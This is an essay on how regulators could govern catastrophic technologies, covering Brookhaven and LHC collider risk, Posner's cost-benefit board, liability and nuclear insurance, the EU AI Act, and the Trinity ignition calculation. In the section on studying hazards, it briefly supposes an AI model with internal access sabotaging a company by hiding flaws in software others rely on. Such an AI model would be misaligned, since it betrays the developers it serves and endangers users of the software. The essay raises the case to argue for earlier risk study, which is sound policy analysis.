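# What a regulator could require of developers of catastrophic technologies: prior study of hazards, monitoring, redundant safeguards and bans on destructive uses

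## The idea of a regulator for catastrophic technologies

A catastrophic technology is one whose misuse or failure could do serious harm on a global scale. Engineered pathogens are the usual example. Writers on the subject also list advanced artificial intelligence and self-replicating nanotechnology, meaning molecule-sized machines that could copy themselves. Since about 2000, scientists and lawyers have argued over what governments should do about such technologies while they are still in development. Some want researchers to stop. Others want a regulator that can inspect and refuse projects, and a few think the state should fund safety research and leave developers unregulated.

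One early case concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York, which started up in 2000. Physicists planned to use it to smash gold nuclei together. The work was almost certainly harmless, but a collision might conceivably produce a strangelet, a clump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If the clump was stable and carried a negative charge (physicists thought both very unlikely), it would fuse with the nuclei around it, convert them into strange matter and grow, until the Earth was a sphere about 100 metres across. *Anti-Prognostication* (Stone, 2005) notes that the first safety assessment, which dismissed the danger, came from four scientists whom the laboratory had picked and who arguably had a career interest in the machine's success.

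Suppose an official had held authority over the laboratory. She could have ordered it to study the hazard before building anything, using assessors it had not chosen, and withheld permission to turn on the beam until the evidence satisfied her. Once the machine was running, she could have required continuous monitoring and prompt reports of anything unexpected. She could also have required redundant safeguards, so that one failure would not lead to an accident, and banned destructive uses of the machine.

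Redundancy and use bans would have done little at Brookhaven. Nobody builds a collider as a weapon, and Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, sees no evident way to limit the strangelet risk except to close or sharply restrict that kind of research. Both matter more in a virus laboratory, where a second barrier can contain a leak and the skills that produce a vaccine can also produce a weapon. The five powers (study, permission, monitoring, redundancy and use bans) are a way of ordering many proposals that different people made for different technologies, and most proposals include only some of them.

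A hazard is something that can cause harm, so a strangelet would be a hazard however unlikely it was. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its size. At Brookhaven the probability was tiny, but the harm would have been total. Whether the risk was large or negligible therefore depended on exactly how small the probability was, which nobody could measure directly.

A mandate is a legally binding requirement on a developer. Nanotechnologists have published guidelines that would limit their machines to power sources not found in nature, so that an escaped machine could not keep running. These guidelines are voluntary, so a developer who ignores them breaks no law. They would become a mandate if a regulator could punish breaches. Such a rule would be ex ante regulation, which applies before harm occurs. Ex post regulation applies afterwards, mostly through penalties and lawsuits. It deters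 people by making them fear having to pay, but no one could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone, such as one caused by a strangelet.

Writers disagree about how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, set the threshold at ten million deaths and reserve the word "existential" for risks of human extinction. Parson would draw the line at the destruction of advanced civilisation. The threshold determines which laboratories a regulator may enter. A regulator limited to extinction risks would have no power over a virus that could kill a quarter of humanity, so the lower threshold of ten million deaths seems more sensible.

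### Joy and relinquishment

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) set the terms of the debate. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was not opposed to technology, but he worried that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differ from the weapons of the twentieth century in two ways. First, they mainly require knowledge, so a small group or even one person might misuse them. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes also tended to be large. Second, the products of the newer technologies may replicate, so unlike a bomb, which explodes once, they could keep multiplying after they escape.

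Joy thought defences would be no safer than the threat. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested a nanotechnological shield, a sort of immune system for the biosphere that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that it might develop an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere itself. The only option he saw left was "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

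He cited as precedents the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. These precedents support less than he wanted. The United States gave up a weapon but continued its work in microbiology, so its example is a good argument for banning destructive uses but a weak one for closing a field of research.

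Relinquishment would also need a regulator. Joy accepted that somebody would have to verify it, with a regime like the one for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, and that inspections would intrude on privacy and trade secrets. He also saw that a ban would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, and the two look much alike in these fields.

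Critics attacked the breadth of the proposal. An essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argued that nanotechnology results from a general trend towards miniaturisation, which many separate projects pursue for different ends. It argued that abandoning the whole field would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. The essay did accept relinquishment "at the right level", which is close to a ban on particular uses. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) objected to the forecast behind the proposal, arguing that technological prophets have tunnel vision and overlook how society tempers a technology as it develops. Regulation, once established, is one way society does this.

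### Posner's review board

Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge known for applying economics to law, made a narrower proposal in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, Congress would pass a law sending research projects in dangerous areas to a federal catastrophic-risks assessment board, and the board would forbid any project that created an undue risk to human survival. (The lawyer Grant Wilson later proposed expert review under a treaty.)

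The decision then depends on what counts as "undue". Posner's test was cost-benefit analysis, and Stone describes how he applied it to the Brookhaven collider. The machine cost $600 million to build. Running it for ten years at $130 million a year adds $1.1 billion, discounted at 3 per cent a year, for a total of $1.7 billion. Posner put the benefits at $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion over the same period at the same discount rate. Leaving aside the risk of a strangelet disaster, the benefits exceed the costs by $400 million.

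Posner then estimated the cost of extinction at $600 trillion. He took the six billion people then alive, doubled the number as a crude allowance for future generations, and valued each life at $50,000. With a one in ten million chance of disaster each year, the expected loss is $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the decade. Including this loss, the collider's costs exceed its benefits by $100 million, and Posner concluded that it should close, at least for a time.

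The problem is the probability, which Posner interpolated between the estimates of two expert teams, one at Brookhaven and one at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Both teams' estimates were upper bounds, based partly on the fact that cosmic rays have struck the Moon throughout its history without destroying it. Applying Posner's arithmetic to the bounds Parson gives produces the following results.

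| Chance of disaster per year | Origin of the figure | Expected loss over ten years | Net value of the collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | Brookhaven team, alternative case | about $100 billion | about –$100 billion |
| 1 in 500,000 | Brookhaven team, main case | about $10 billion | about –$10 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | Posner | about $500 million | about –$100 million |
| 1 in 500 million | CERN team | about $10 million | about +$390 million |
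| 1 in 500 billion | Brookhaven team, alternative case | about $10,000 | about +$400 million |

The $50,000 value placed on a life is just as questionable. Parson finds no good reason for it, and calculates that a conventional value would raise the cost of the catastrophe 40 to 100 times. At Posner's probability, the expected loss would then be $20 billion or more, and the collider would fail the test badly. A few years of safe operation are weak evidence about an event with odds of one in ten million a year, though Quirk (2006), reviewing the book, observed that the machine had been running since 2000 "and we are all well".

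Parson concludes that the calculations help to frame the question but cannot answer it. In his view, whether to limit research because of a minute chance of annihilation is a collective choice between prudence and the expansion of human knowledge. A board could still be set up, but its members would be making a political judgement, whatever their calculations showed. Slate's *Risky Business* made the same point more forcefully, objecting that Posner wanted experts to settle differences that only political negotiation can resolve. It also gave the board little chance of being adopted.

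Libertarians had a different complaint. A review from the Mises Institute called the state the greatest danger to human life and blamed it for many of the risks in the book. This objection has some merit, since governments built the nuclear and biological arsenals, and a board that answers to a government may be slow to restrain that government's own laboratories. The objection is weaker against a board that reviews private firms.

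Arvidsson (2023), in a thesis on the later controversy over CERN's Large Hadron Collider, suggests an approach that doesn't require knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Legal review would cover the reliability of the scientific work that assesses the risk, but not the size of the risk. At Brookhaven, an official with the power to conduct such a review could have objected to how the laboratory chose its assessors without taking a position on the physics of strange quarks.

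The United States has so far enacted a milder measure than Posner's veto. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years (Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues, 2024). The Act makes the government, rather than the developer, responsible for studying the risk. LawAI's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), a draft presidential order, would similarly have the White House office that reviews regulations convene a working group on such risks.

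### Hughes and regulation

James Hughes, a public policy scholar at Trinity College in Connecticut, shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) argues that bans on whole technologies "cannot and will not be implemented" and would be a mistake in any case.

Hughes's main reason is dual use, meaning that a technology has both beneficial and destructive uses. Nuclear fission is an example, since a reactor that supplies electricity also produces material for bombs. Governments wanted the electricity, so they never seriously considered giving up fission. In 1957 they set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the safety of peaceful nuclear work and investigates states that may be using it as cover for making weapons. Hughes thinks this approach has made only slight progress, but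 he finds no other with a better record. He expects governments to keep genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI too, because few countries will forgo the cures and cheap energy these could bring.

Hughes also argues that defence requires research, because a complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would hold back the vaccines and detectors that people would need if somebody else used those pathogens. Joy admired the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as an act of relinquishment, but Hughes points out that the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their weapons programmes after signing it. The convention had no inspectors, however, so Soviet cheating is stronger evidence against unverified promises than against Joy, who wanted verification. Hughes's point about defence still holds, since any inspectorate will miss something and a country that had stopped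 all research would be unprepared for an attack.

Well-meant research can still be dangerous. Hughes cites Australian scientists who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and instead produced a strain of mousepox that killed every mouse it infected. The example supports his case for supervising such work.

Technology can also reduce some dangers. Biodefence research helps against new natural diseases such as SARS and avian flu, and Hughes adds that technology could help against asteroid impacts and other natural disasters. He suggests that, over several decades, renouncing technology might be more dangerous than developing it. The argument is stronger for disease than for asteroids. Parson reports that an asteroid large enough to kill most people strikes once every 50 to 100 million years, and he guesses that the chance of a catastrophic bioterrorist attack is between 1 in 100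 and 1 in 10,000 per year. If those figures are even roughly right, the threat of asteroids is a poor reason to tolerate dangerous biology.

Hughes welcomes voluntary codes as a first step but thinks them inadequate on their own. He wants regulation that is "global and prophylactic", in force in every country before the first disaster, unlike the rules for drugs, cars and toasters. He admits that powerful international agencies may sound as quixotic as relinquishment. This admission damages his case, because states that would turn away inspectors under a ban could also do so under a regulatory treaty. A better defence of his position is that regulation leaves a lawful route to the benefits, so developers who can get a permit have less reason to hide.

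### Funding safe research instead

Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the legal scholar John McGinnis opposes government regulation of the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. He argues that government should instead fund projects that aim to make AGI safe. Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite him among the writers who think AGI is much easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons, and who warn that limits on research in one country might lead others to speed up. If these writers are right, mandates slow down the developers who obey them and let others take the lead. Grants avoid this problem because they give developers no reason to hide their work.

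Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that any solution must ensure that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, are either safe or unable to do great harm. McGinnis's policy of grants would not let officials stop a careless developer from building a dangerous system, even if public money produced an excellent safe one. Sotala and Yampolskiy are less worried than McGinnis about secret research, because work at the frontier tends to need large investments that governments might notice. They are "generally supportive of regulation", mainly because an arms race seems to them one of the worst possible outcomes, though they do not know which form of regulation would work best.

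Hughes wanted governments to fund safety research as well as impose mandates, arguing that private firms see little profit in preventing a hypothetical apocalypse. He cited Bioshield, a US programme begun in 2004 to buy vaccines and treatments against biological weapons. It struggled to attract drug companies because almost the only customers would be governments building stockpiles. He proposed a targeted tax on the firms that profit from dangerous technologies, to fund research on safer designs and defences.

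## How ordinary product-safety regulation works, and which of its assumptions fail for catastrophes

Governments let companies sell most dangerous products without asking permission first. In the European Union, for example, the law sets broad safety requirements for electrical appliances such as toasters, including protection from shocks and burns. A design standard, written by a private standards body, turns these requirements into specific tests. If the manufacturer follows the standard, officials presume that the toaster complies with the law. The manufacturer runs the tests, files the evidence, signs a declaration and marks the toaster with the letters CE. Under this system, called self-certification, no official examines the toaster before it reaches the shops.

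*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) describes the wider system, called the New Legislative Framework, which also covers toys, construction products and medical devices. The framework rests on the view that a manufacturer should assess its own design and production process because it knows them best. Some goods also need an assessment by an independent body. Market surveillance authorities supervise products after they go on sale, and can order the manufacturer to correct a dangerous product, withdraw it from the market or recall it from customers.

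The United States lets carmakers certify their own vehicles too, and under this system General Motors sold small cars with a defective ignition switch. The switch turned so easily that a jolt or a heavy key ring could move it out of the "run" position on the road, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's engineers knew of problems with the switch by 2004, and federal officials considered an investigation in 2007 but decided against one. American law gives a carmaker five working days to report a safety defect after identifying it. GM began its recall in 2014 and eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars.

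Liability deals with the harm that a recall comes too late to prevent. In the EU and most American states, a person injured by a defective product must prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. GM set up a compensation fund, which accepted claims for 124 deaths and paid out nearly $600 million in all. A company that expects to pay such sums has an incentive to fix its switches early, though GM's conduct suggests that the incentive is not always strong enough. The process was slow, but it ended the danger, and the company could afford to pay the families.

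### Products that already need approval

Some ordinary products face much stricter rules. Kaminski and Selbst cite a contrast between the CE system and the regulation of medicines, in which a public authority such as the European Medicines Agency assesses a drug itself before anyone may sell it. Aviation authorities certify the design of an airliner before it carries passengers. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build or operate a reactor. These are all forms of approval regulation, which forbids an activity until a regulator permits it.

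This weakens Hughes's contrast with drugs, cars and toasters, because drug regulators already try to act before the first patient is harmed. His point about global reach is stronger. A country can refuse a bad drug that its neighbour has approved, but it has no such choice about a contagious virus that escapes from its neighbour's laboratory.

Approval works best when the regulator can later reverse its decision. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration once had strong powers before a medical product went on sale but weak ones afterwards. Until Congress gave it more power, it usually had to name a dangerous product publicly and hope that the manufacturer would withdraw it. The US Department of Agriculture lost all authority over a genetically modified crop once it had approved it. Marchant and Stevens suspect that this made the department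 too cautious, since it could not correct a mistake. The same reasoning supports great caution with any technology that nobody can withdraw after its release.

### Learning from accidents

Rules for toasters and cars assume that society can learn from accidents, that a manufacturer can withdraw a faulty product, that courts can identify the victims and whoever harmed them, and that the manufacturer can pay. People who want stricter rules for catastrophic technologies argue that all these assumptions fail for such technologies. Two cases help to test this argument: a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory, and an AI model whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers learned in training), so that anyone with suitable computers can download, run and alter it.

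Marchant and Stevens make a good case for trial and error. Nobody can reliably predict what a new technology will do, so regulators who act in advance may restrict it because of risks that never appear. They quote James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who regretted the limits on genetic research in the 1970s and warned against postponing useful experiments "for fear of dangers that can't be quantified". Accidents provide evidence. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, American regulators worried that an owner might be unable to pay for cleaning up its plant, so they began to require property insurance. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

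People can learn from an accident only if they survive it in good enough shape to use the lesson. Marchant and Stevens accept this, and would allow experiments that make the H5N1 bird flu virus more contagious only under the strictest safeguards, if at all, because an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible. People can still learn from smaller escapes. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and health officials contained it each time. They might not have been able to contain a virus that spread more easily.

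For AI, Marchant and Stevens preferred monitoring and built-in "kill switches" because they considered the danger from superintelligent machines too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up the benefits. They wrote this five years before the release of ChatGPT, and the danger looks less distant now. Published models have caused plenty of minor harms that regulators can learn from. EU lawmakers, for example, banned AI systems that create fake nude images of real people after such apps had spread. But a history of minor harms is poor evidence about a rare, very large one, such as an attack with a pathogen that a model helped to design.

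### Withdrawing the product

GM could recall cars by asking drivers to bring them to a dealer, but nobody can recall a virus, which an infected person may pass on before feeling ill. The nearest substitutes for a recall are stockpiles of vaccines and drugs, which Marchant and Stevens recommend, and "suicide genes" that would kill a modified microbe outside its intended site. Both limit the harm only if somebody has prepared them before a microbe escapes, so a regulator would have to require them in advance.

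AI models vary more in how fully they can be recalled. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it within minutes, and more completely than any carmaker can recall a car. A developer that has published the weights can delete its own copy and issue a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install the correction. A kill switch is little help, because a user who can alter the model can remove the switch.

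EU lawmakers had to deal with this difference when they banned the fake nude images. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) expects a provider to respond when users get round its safeguards, but only with measures that are reasonable for the system. The factors to consider include how the provider released the system, such as through open-source release. A developer that has given its model away may therefore have fewer duties afterwards than one that kept control of it. This is fair, since nobody should have to do the impossible, but it means the most important duties for published weights have to apply before publication.

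### Identifying the victims and the cause

After a crash, an investigator can examine the ignition switch in the wreck. Marchant and Stevens describe a much harder case, in which a person's lungs are damaged by carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that many firms put in their products. The victim may not know which firm's nanotubes she inhaled. When they wrote, she would have had no studies of exposed people to use in court, and the few animal studies had mixed results. The damage might also take decades to appear, and by then the manufacturer could have closed and the deadline for suing could have passed.

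Liability would be even harder to apply to a pandemic. Doctors can identify many of the sick, but tracing their infections to a particular laboratory is much harder. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Even if the origin were clear, there could be millions of claimants in almost every country. Courts would also struggle to value indirect losses, such as those from closed schools and failed businesses.

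When a model's weights can be downloaded, the victims of an attack that used it may be easy to find. A hospital, for example, knows when an attacker has shut down its computers. It is harder to show which model the attacker used, whether somebody had modified it since its release, and whether the attack would have failed without it. The last is especially hard to show if several models offer similar help, because the developer can argue that the attacker would have used a rival's model instead.

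### The judgment-proof problem

Even if a court could settle all these questions, the developer might be unable to pay. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof", because a court can take no more than the defendant owns. This gives the developer less incentive to take care and makes victims less likely to be compensated.

A precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion loss by 1 in 1,000 is worth $1 billion to society. But a firm with $50 billion in assets can lose only those assets in a disaster, so the precaution is worth $50 million to the firm. In general, the firm multiplies the reduction in risk by the loss or by its own assets, whichever is smaller.

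If the precaution costs $200 million, society would gain a net $800 million, but the firm would be $150 million worse off and so has a financial reason to refuse. Raising the damages would not help, because the firm already stands to lose everything it has. A regulator can avoid this problem by ordering the precaution, if it knows enough to recognise a good one.

The gap is wider for smaller developers. A start-up with $10 million would value the same precaution at $10,000, and a large company could put itself in a similar position by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. Many virus laboratories belong to universities, which could not pay for the damage from a pandemic. A small company or a group of volunteers can publish model weights. A firm may also go bankrupt before the claims arrive. After its 2009 bankruptcy, GM argued in court that the reorganised company was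 protected from many claims over its older cars.

The calculation leaves out some motives. Managers care about their reputations and may fear prison, and a pandemic could kill them and their families. A real firm might therefore pay more than $50 million for the precaution. But these motives seem unlikely to regularly make up a twentyfold difference, especially in a firm that is racing its competitors and thinks a disaster improbable.

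### Compulsory insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

Requiring developers to buy insurance would partly solve this problem. Marchant and Stevens point to American hazardous-waste sites, which must set money aside and carry liability insurance as conditions of their permits. In the example above, the law could require cover for the whole $1 trillion. An insurer that understood the precaution would expect to pay out $1 billion less on average if the firm adopted it, and could lower the premium by that amount. The firm would then spend the $200 million because it would save more than that on its premium.

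No insurer could pay $1 trillion, so the insurer would be judgment-proof too. Marchant and Stevens also object that compulsory insurance works like a tax from which older, competing technologies are exempt, and that it burdens small firms most. They would therefore reserve it for the most dangerous new technologies. For those, the burden on small firms may be an advantage, since liability fails to deter firms that cannot pay for the harm they might do.

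The best-known scheme is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, when companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors without a limit on what they might owe. The Act caps the industry's liability for each accident and provides a fund for victims up to the cap. In return, reactor owners accept all liability to the public within the cap and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

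The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of funding. First, each site must carry $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell, which would cover 0.05 per cent of the loss in the example. If the damage exceeds this, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to $158 million per reactor. The two layers together provide $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a 5 per cent surcharge. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything beyond that, and the Act does not specify a source of funds.

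The scheme has worked for accidents of moderate size. During the Three Mile Island emergency, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and some families later returned unspent money. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has yet required the second layer.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan did far more damage, which media reports put above $90 billion for the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar accident, with releases from three reactors at one American site, would be $47.8 billion. Taxpayers or the victims would have to bear the remaining damage of more than $42 billion.

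Sharing the cost also weakens the incentive to prevent an accident. An owner whose reactor fails pays the same amount per reactor into the second layer as every other owner, at most $165.9 million with the surcharge. If a precaution cuts the chance of a $90 billion accident at one reactor by 1 in 1,000, it is worth $90 million to the public but saves the owner only about $166,000 in these payments. The owner has stronger reasons to be careful, because it would lose the reactor and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can take away its licence.

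Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, because owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get money more quickly and reliably than they would from ordinary lawsuits. Both seem to be right, since the critics are talking about deterrence and the supporters about compensation. Hughes also complains that the Act let nuclear power go ahead without ensuring that the industry developed safe long-term storage for its waste. An insurance scheme can thus make a technology easier to build while leaving other people to deal with some of its hazards.

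A pool for AI developers would have far fewer members than the nuclear one. If ten companies each contributed $158 million, they would raise about $1.6 billion. They could agree to contribute much more, but even the whole nuclear fund would cover less than 2 per cent of a $1 trillion loss. Insurance is worth having for accidents that people can recover from, but a regulator would still need other powers to prevent accidents that they can't.

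### The EU AI Act's high-risk rules

The European Union has nevertheless applied ordinary product-safety regulation to AI. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the AI Act takes its basic vocabulary, including "provider", "placing on the market" and "conformity assessment", from a 2008 decision on product safety. The Act bans a short list of practices, leaves most AI alone, and applies the product-safety rules to a category in between, called "high-risk" systems.

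Most systems in the EU AI Act's "high-risk" category could treat people unfairly or injure some of them, but few could cause a global disaster. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring, education, biometric identification and the running of critical infrastructure. The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which are more likely to help someone make a pathogen.

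Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must show that it has a quality management system, technical documentation covering areas such as risk management and human oversight, and a plan for monitoring the system after release. It can then add the CE mark. If the provider later substantially modifies the system, it must repeat the assessment.

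Who carries out the assessment depends on the use. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems for every use listed in Annex III except biometrics. A provider of biometric systems may do so only if it has fully applied official standards. Otherwise it needs a "notified body", an independent organisation authorised to check products. AI in a product covered by other safety laws follows the procedure for that product. Kaminski and Selbst are surprised that self-certification extends to critical infrastructure. They also note that a provider can declare that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk. In their view, the Act relies on providers to judge their own risks and involves the government mostly after something has gone wrong.

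Self-certification also requires a definite standard, such as a maximum temperature for the parts of a toaster that people touch. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major AI framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms, and cites the legal scholar Martin Ebers's criticism that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial assessment of software that reads emotions from faces. The assessment used a catalogue of checks from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Its result had no legal force under the Act, partly because the European standards were still unfinished.

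The missing standards have delayed the law itself. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products under existing safety laws start on 2 August 2028. The EU said it postponed the rules because the standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly, which would have made compliance more expensive. It also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

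Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies, so a provider that sells one copy in time may keep selling the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. These compromises may be tolerable for a hiring tool, but they would seriously weaken a law against catastrophes, because a dangerous system could reach the market while committees were still writing the standard for it, and then stay there.

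The table compares the rules for toasters and cars with those that the argument about catastrophes supports. The rules for drugs, aircraft and reactors fall between the two.

| | Ordinary product-safety regulation | Regulation of catastrophic technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Standards apply before sale, but officials mostly act after a defect appears | Officials act before dangerous work or release, and continue to supervise afterwards |
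| Burden of proof | The manufacturer declares that the product complies; an authority or injured person must show otherwise | The developer must satisfy a regulator that the work is acceptably safe |
| Evidence | Tests against a published standard, then complaints and accident reports | Hazard studies, tests of dangerous capabilities and reports of near misses |
| Remedy | Repair, recall and damages | Refusal or suspension before harm occurs; containment and prepared countermeasures if it does |
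| Geographical reach | One country or a common market such as the EU | Every country where developers could do the work |

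## Requiring hazards to be studied before development

A duty to study hazards would require a developer to find out what could go wrong before taking the step that makes the harm possible. The developer would have to produce a written account of how the harm might come about, how likely and how large it is, and how confident the assessors are in their findings. But the developer could still proceed after an honest study found a serious danger, unless a regulator also had the power to refuse permission.

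"Before development" can refer to several moments. The table lists four of them for a virus laboratory and for a company that trains AI models.

| Study before | Virus laboratory | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff plan an experiment that could make a virus more contagious | Staff plan to give a small model a dangerous ability in order to study it |
| Building | The laboratory makes the modified virus | The company starts the large training run that will produce a new model |
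| Internal use | Staff use the virus in further experiments | Employees put the finished model to work inside the company |
| Release | The laboratory sends samples elsewhere or begins a field trial | Customers get access, or the company publishes the weights |

The right time to study a technology's hazards depends on when it could first cause harm. A toaster is harmless while it sits in a warehouse, so its maker can test it just before sale. A modified virus is dangerous as soon as it exists, because staff could catch it. An AI model is more like the virus, because its weights can be stolen once training has produced them, even if the company never meant to sell the model. Companies also use new models on their own code and research before releasing them to the public, and a model with access to a company's systems could do damage there, for example by hiding flaws in software that other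 people will rely on. If testing starts only a week before release, the model may already have posed both dangers for months.

A study done early has less to examine. Before a training run, the finished model doesn't exist yet, so the study must rely on a plan and some smaller models. Physicists have faced a similar difficulty when they had to assess a possible global catastrophe on paper, because the experiment that would have settled the question could have caused it.

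### The Trinity calculation

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan that summer to consult Arthur Compton, who led the bomb project's work in Chicago. They concluded that they needed further experiments.

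Hans Bethe, later head of theory at Los Alamos, made an early check. In an interview reproduced in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and quickly persuading the others. He had put it more strongly in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus, saying he "didn't believe it from the first minute". Bethe gave both interviews decades later, after he had been proved right, so he may have made the matter sound more settled than it was in 1942.

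The calculation compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which X-rays, given off by electrons in the air, carry energy away through the surrounding atmosphere. The reaction can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than the X-rays remove it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set this out in a secret report in 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated the rate from the size of the nuclei, a pessimistic assumption. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air grew hotter, but no bomb then under consideration could heat it to the temperatures where the margin was smallest.

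The report came a year after the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Konopinski had shown before the test that the atmosphere would not ignite, though Enrico Fermi still took joking bets on whether the explosion would destroy the world.

Wiescher and Langanke point out that physicists had only theory, and no measurements of the relevant reactions, before the Trinity test, so they could not call ignition of the atmosphere impossible. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to get the data, without directly telling the experimenters why it was wanted. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the 1946 report had assumed, so the report had overstated the risk. A regulator could require developers who lack measurements to make similarly pessimistic assumptions.

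In a popular version of the story, told by Hughes among others, Compton would rather have lost the war to the Nazis than run a risk of 3 in a million or more of destroying the atmosphere. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, in which Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth were more than about three in a million, but "Calculation proved the figures slightly less".

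No known calculation produced such a figure. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no probability in the 1946 report, nor anything from which to derive one. The report left open a remote possibility that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. When Kent approached Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large.

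Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest*, came out three years before Buck's feature and sets a stricter test. In it, he and Oppenheimer agree that the bomb must not be made without a firm and reliable conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea. Because Compton never corrected Buck, Kent infers that he did say what she reported. That is possible, but his silence is weak evidence. The three-in-a-million figure is best read as a remark Compton may have made about how much risk he would accept, not as the result of a study.

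A regulator would need both an estimate of the risk and a limit on it. Kent argues for agreeing on the limit well before the experiment. Otherwise the assessors can choose a limit that their estimate already meets.

The Trinity physicists studied the hazard early and drew cautious conclusions. But they were also designing the bomb, and wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking their work. In 1954, the same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test. The bomb's designers expected it to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

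### The safety of the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN started up near Geneva in 2008, raised a similar question. Critics feared that its collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would settle inside the Earth and consume it. CERN's management commissioned a safety report, published in 2003, and a second one as the machine neared completion. The second, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), found no danger.

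Their main argument concerns cosmic rays, particles that reach the Earth from space, some with far more energy than the LHC can supply. They calculated that more than 30 billion trillion sufficiently energetic cosmic rays have hit the Earth since it formed. Those collisions are equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes, and they have not destroyed the planet.

The authors acknowledge a gap in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move fast and might pass through the Earth, whereas one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. They therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes could grow quickly, they would have destroyed these stars long ago. The authors also expected any black hole to vanish almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process that most physicists accept but nobody had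 observed.

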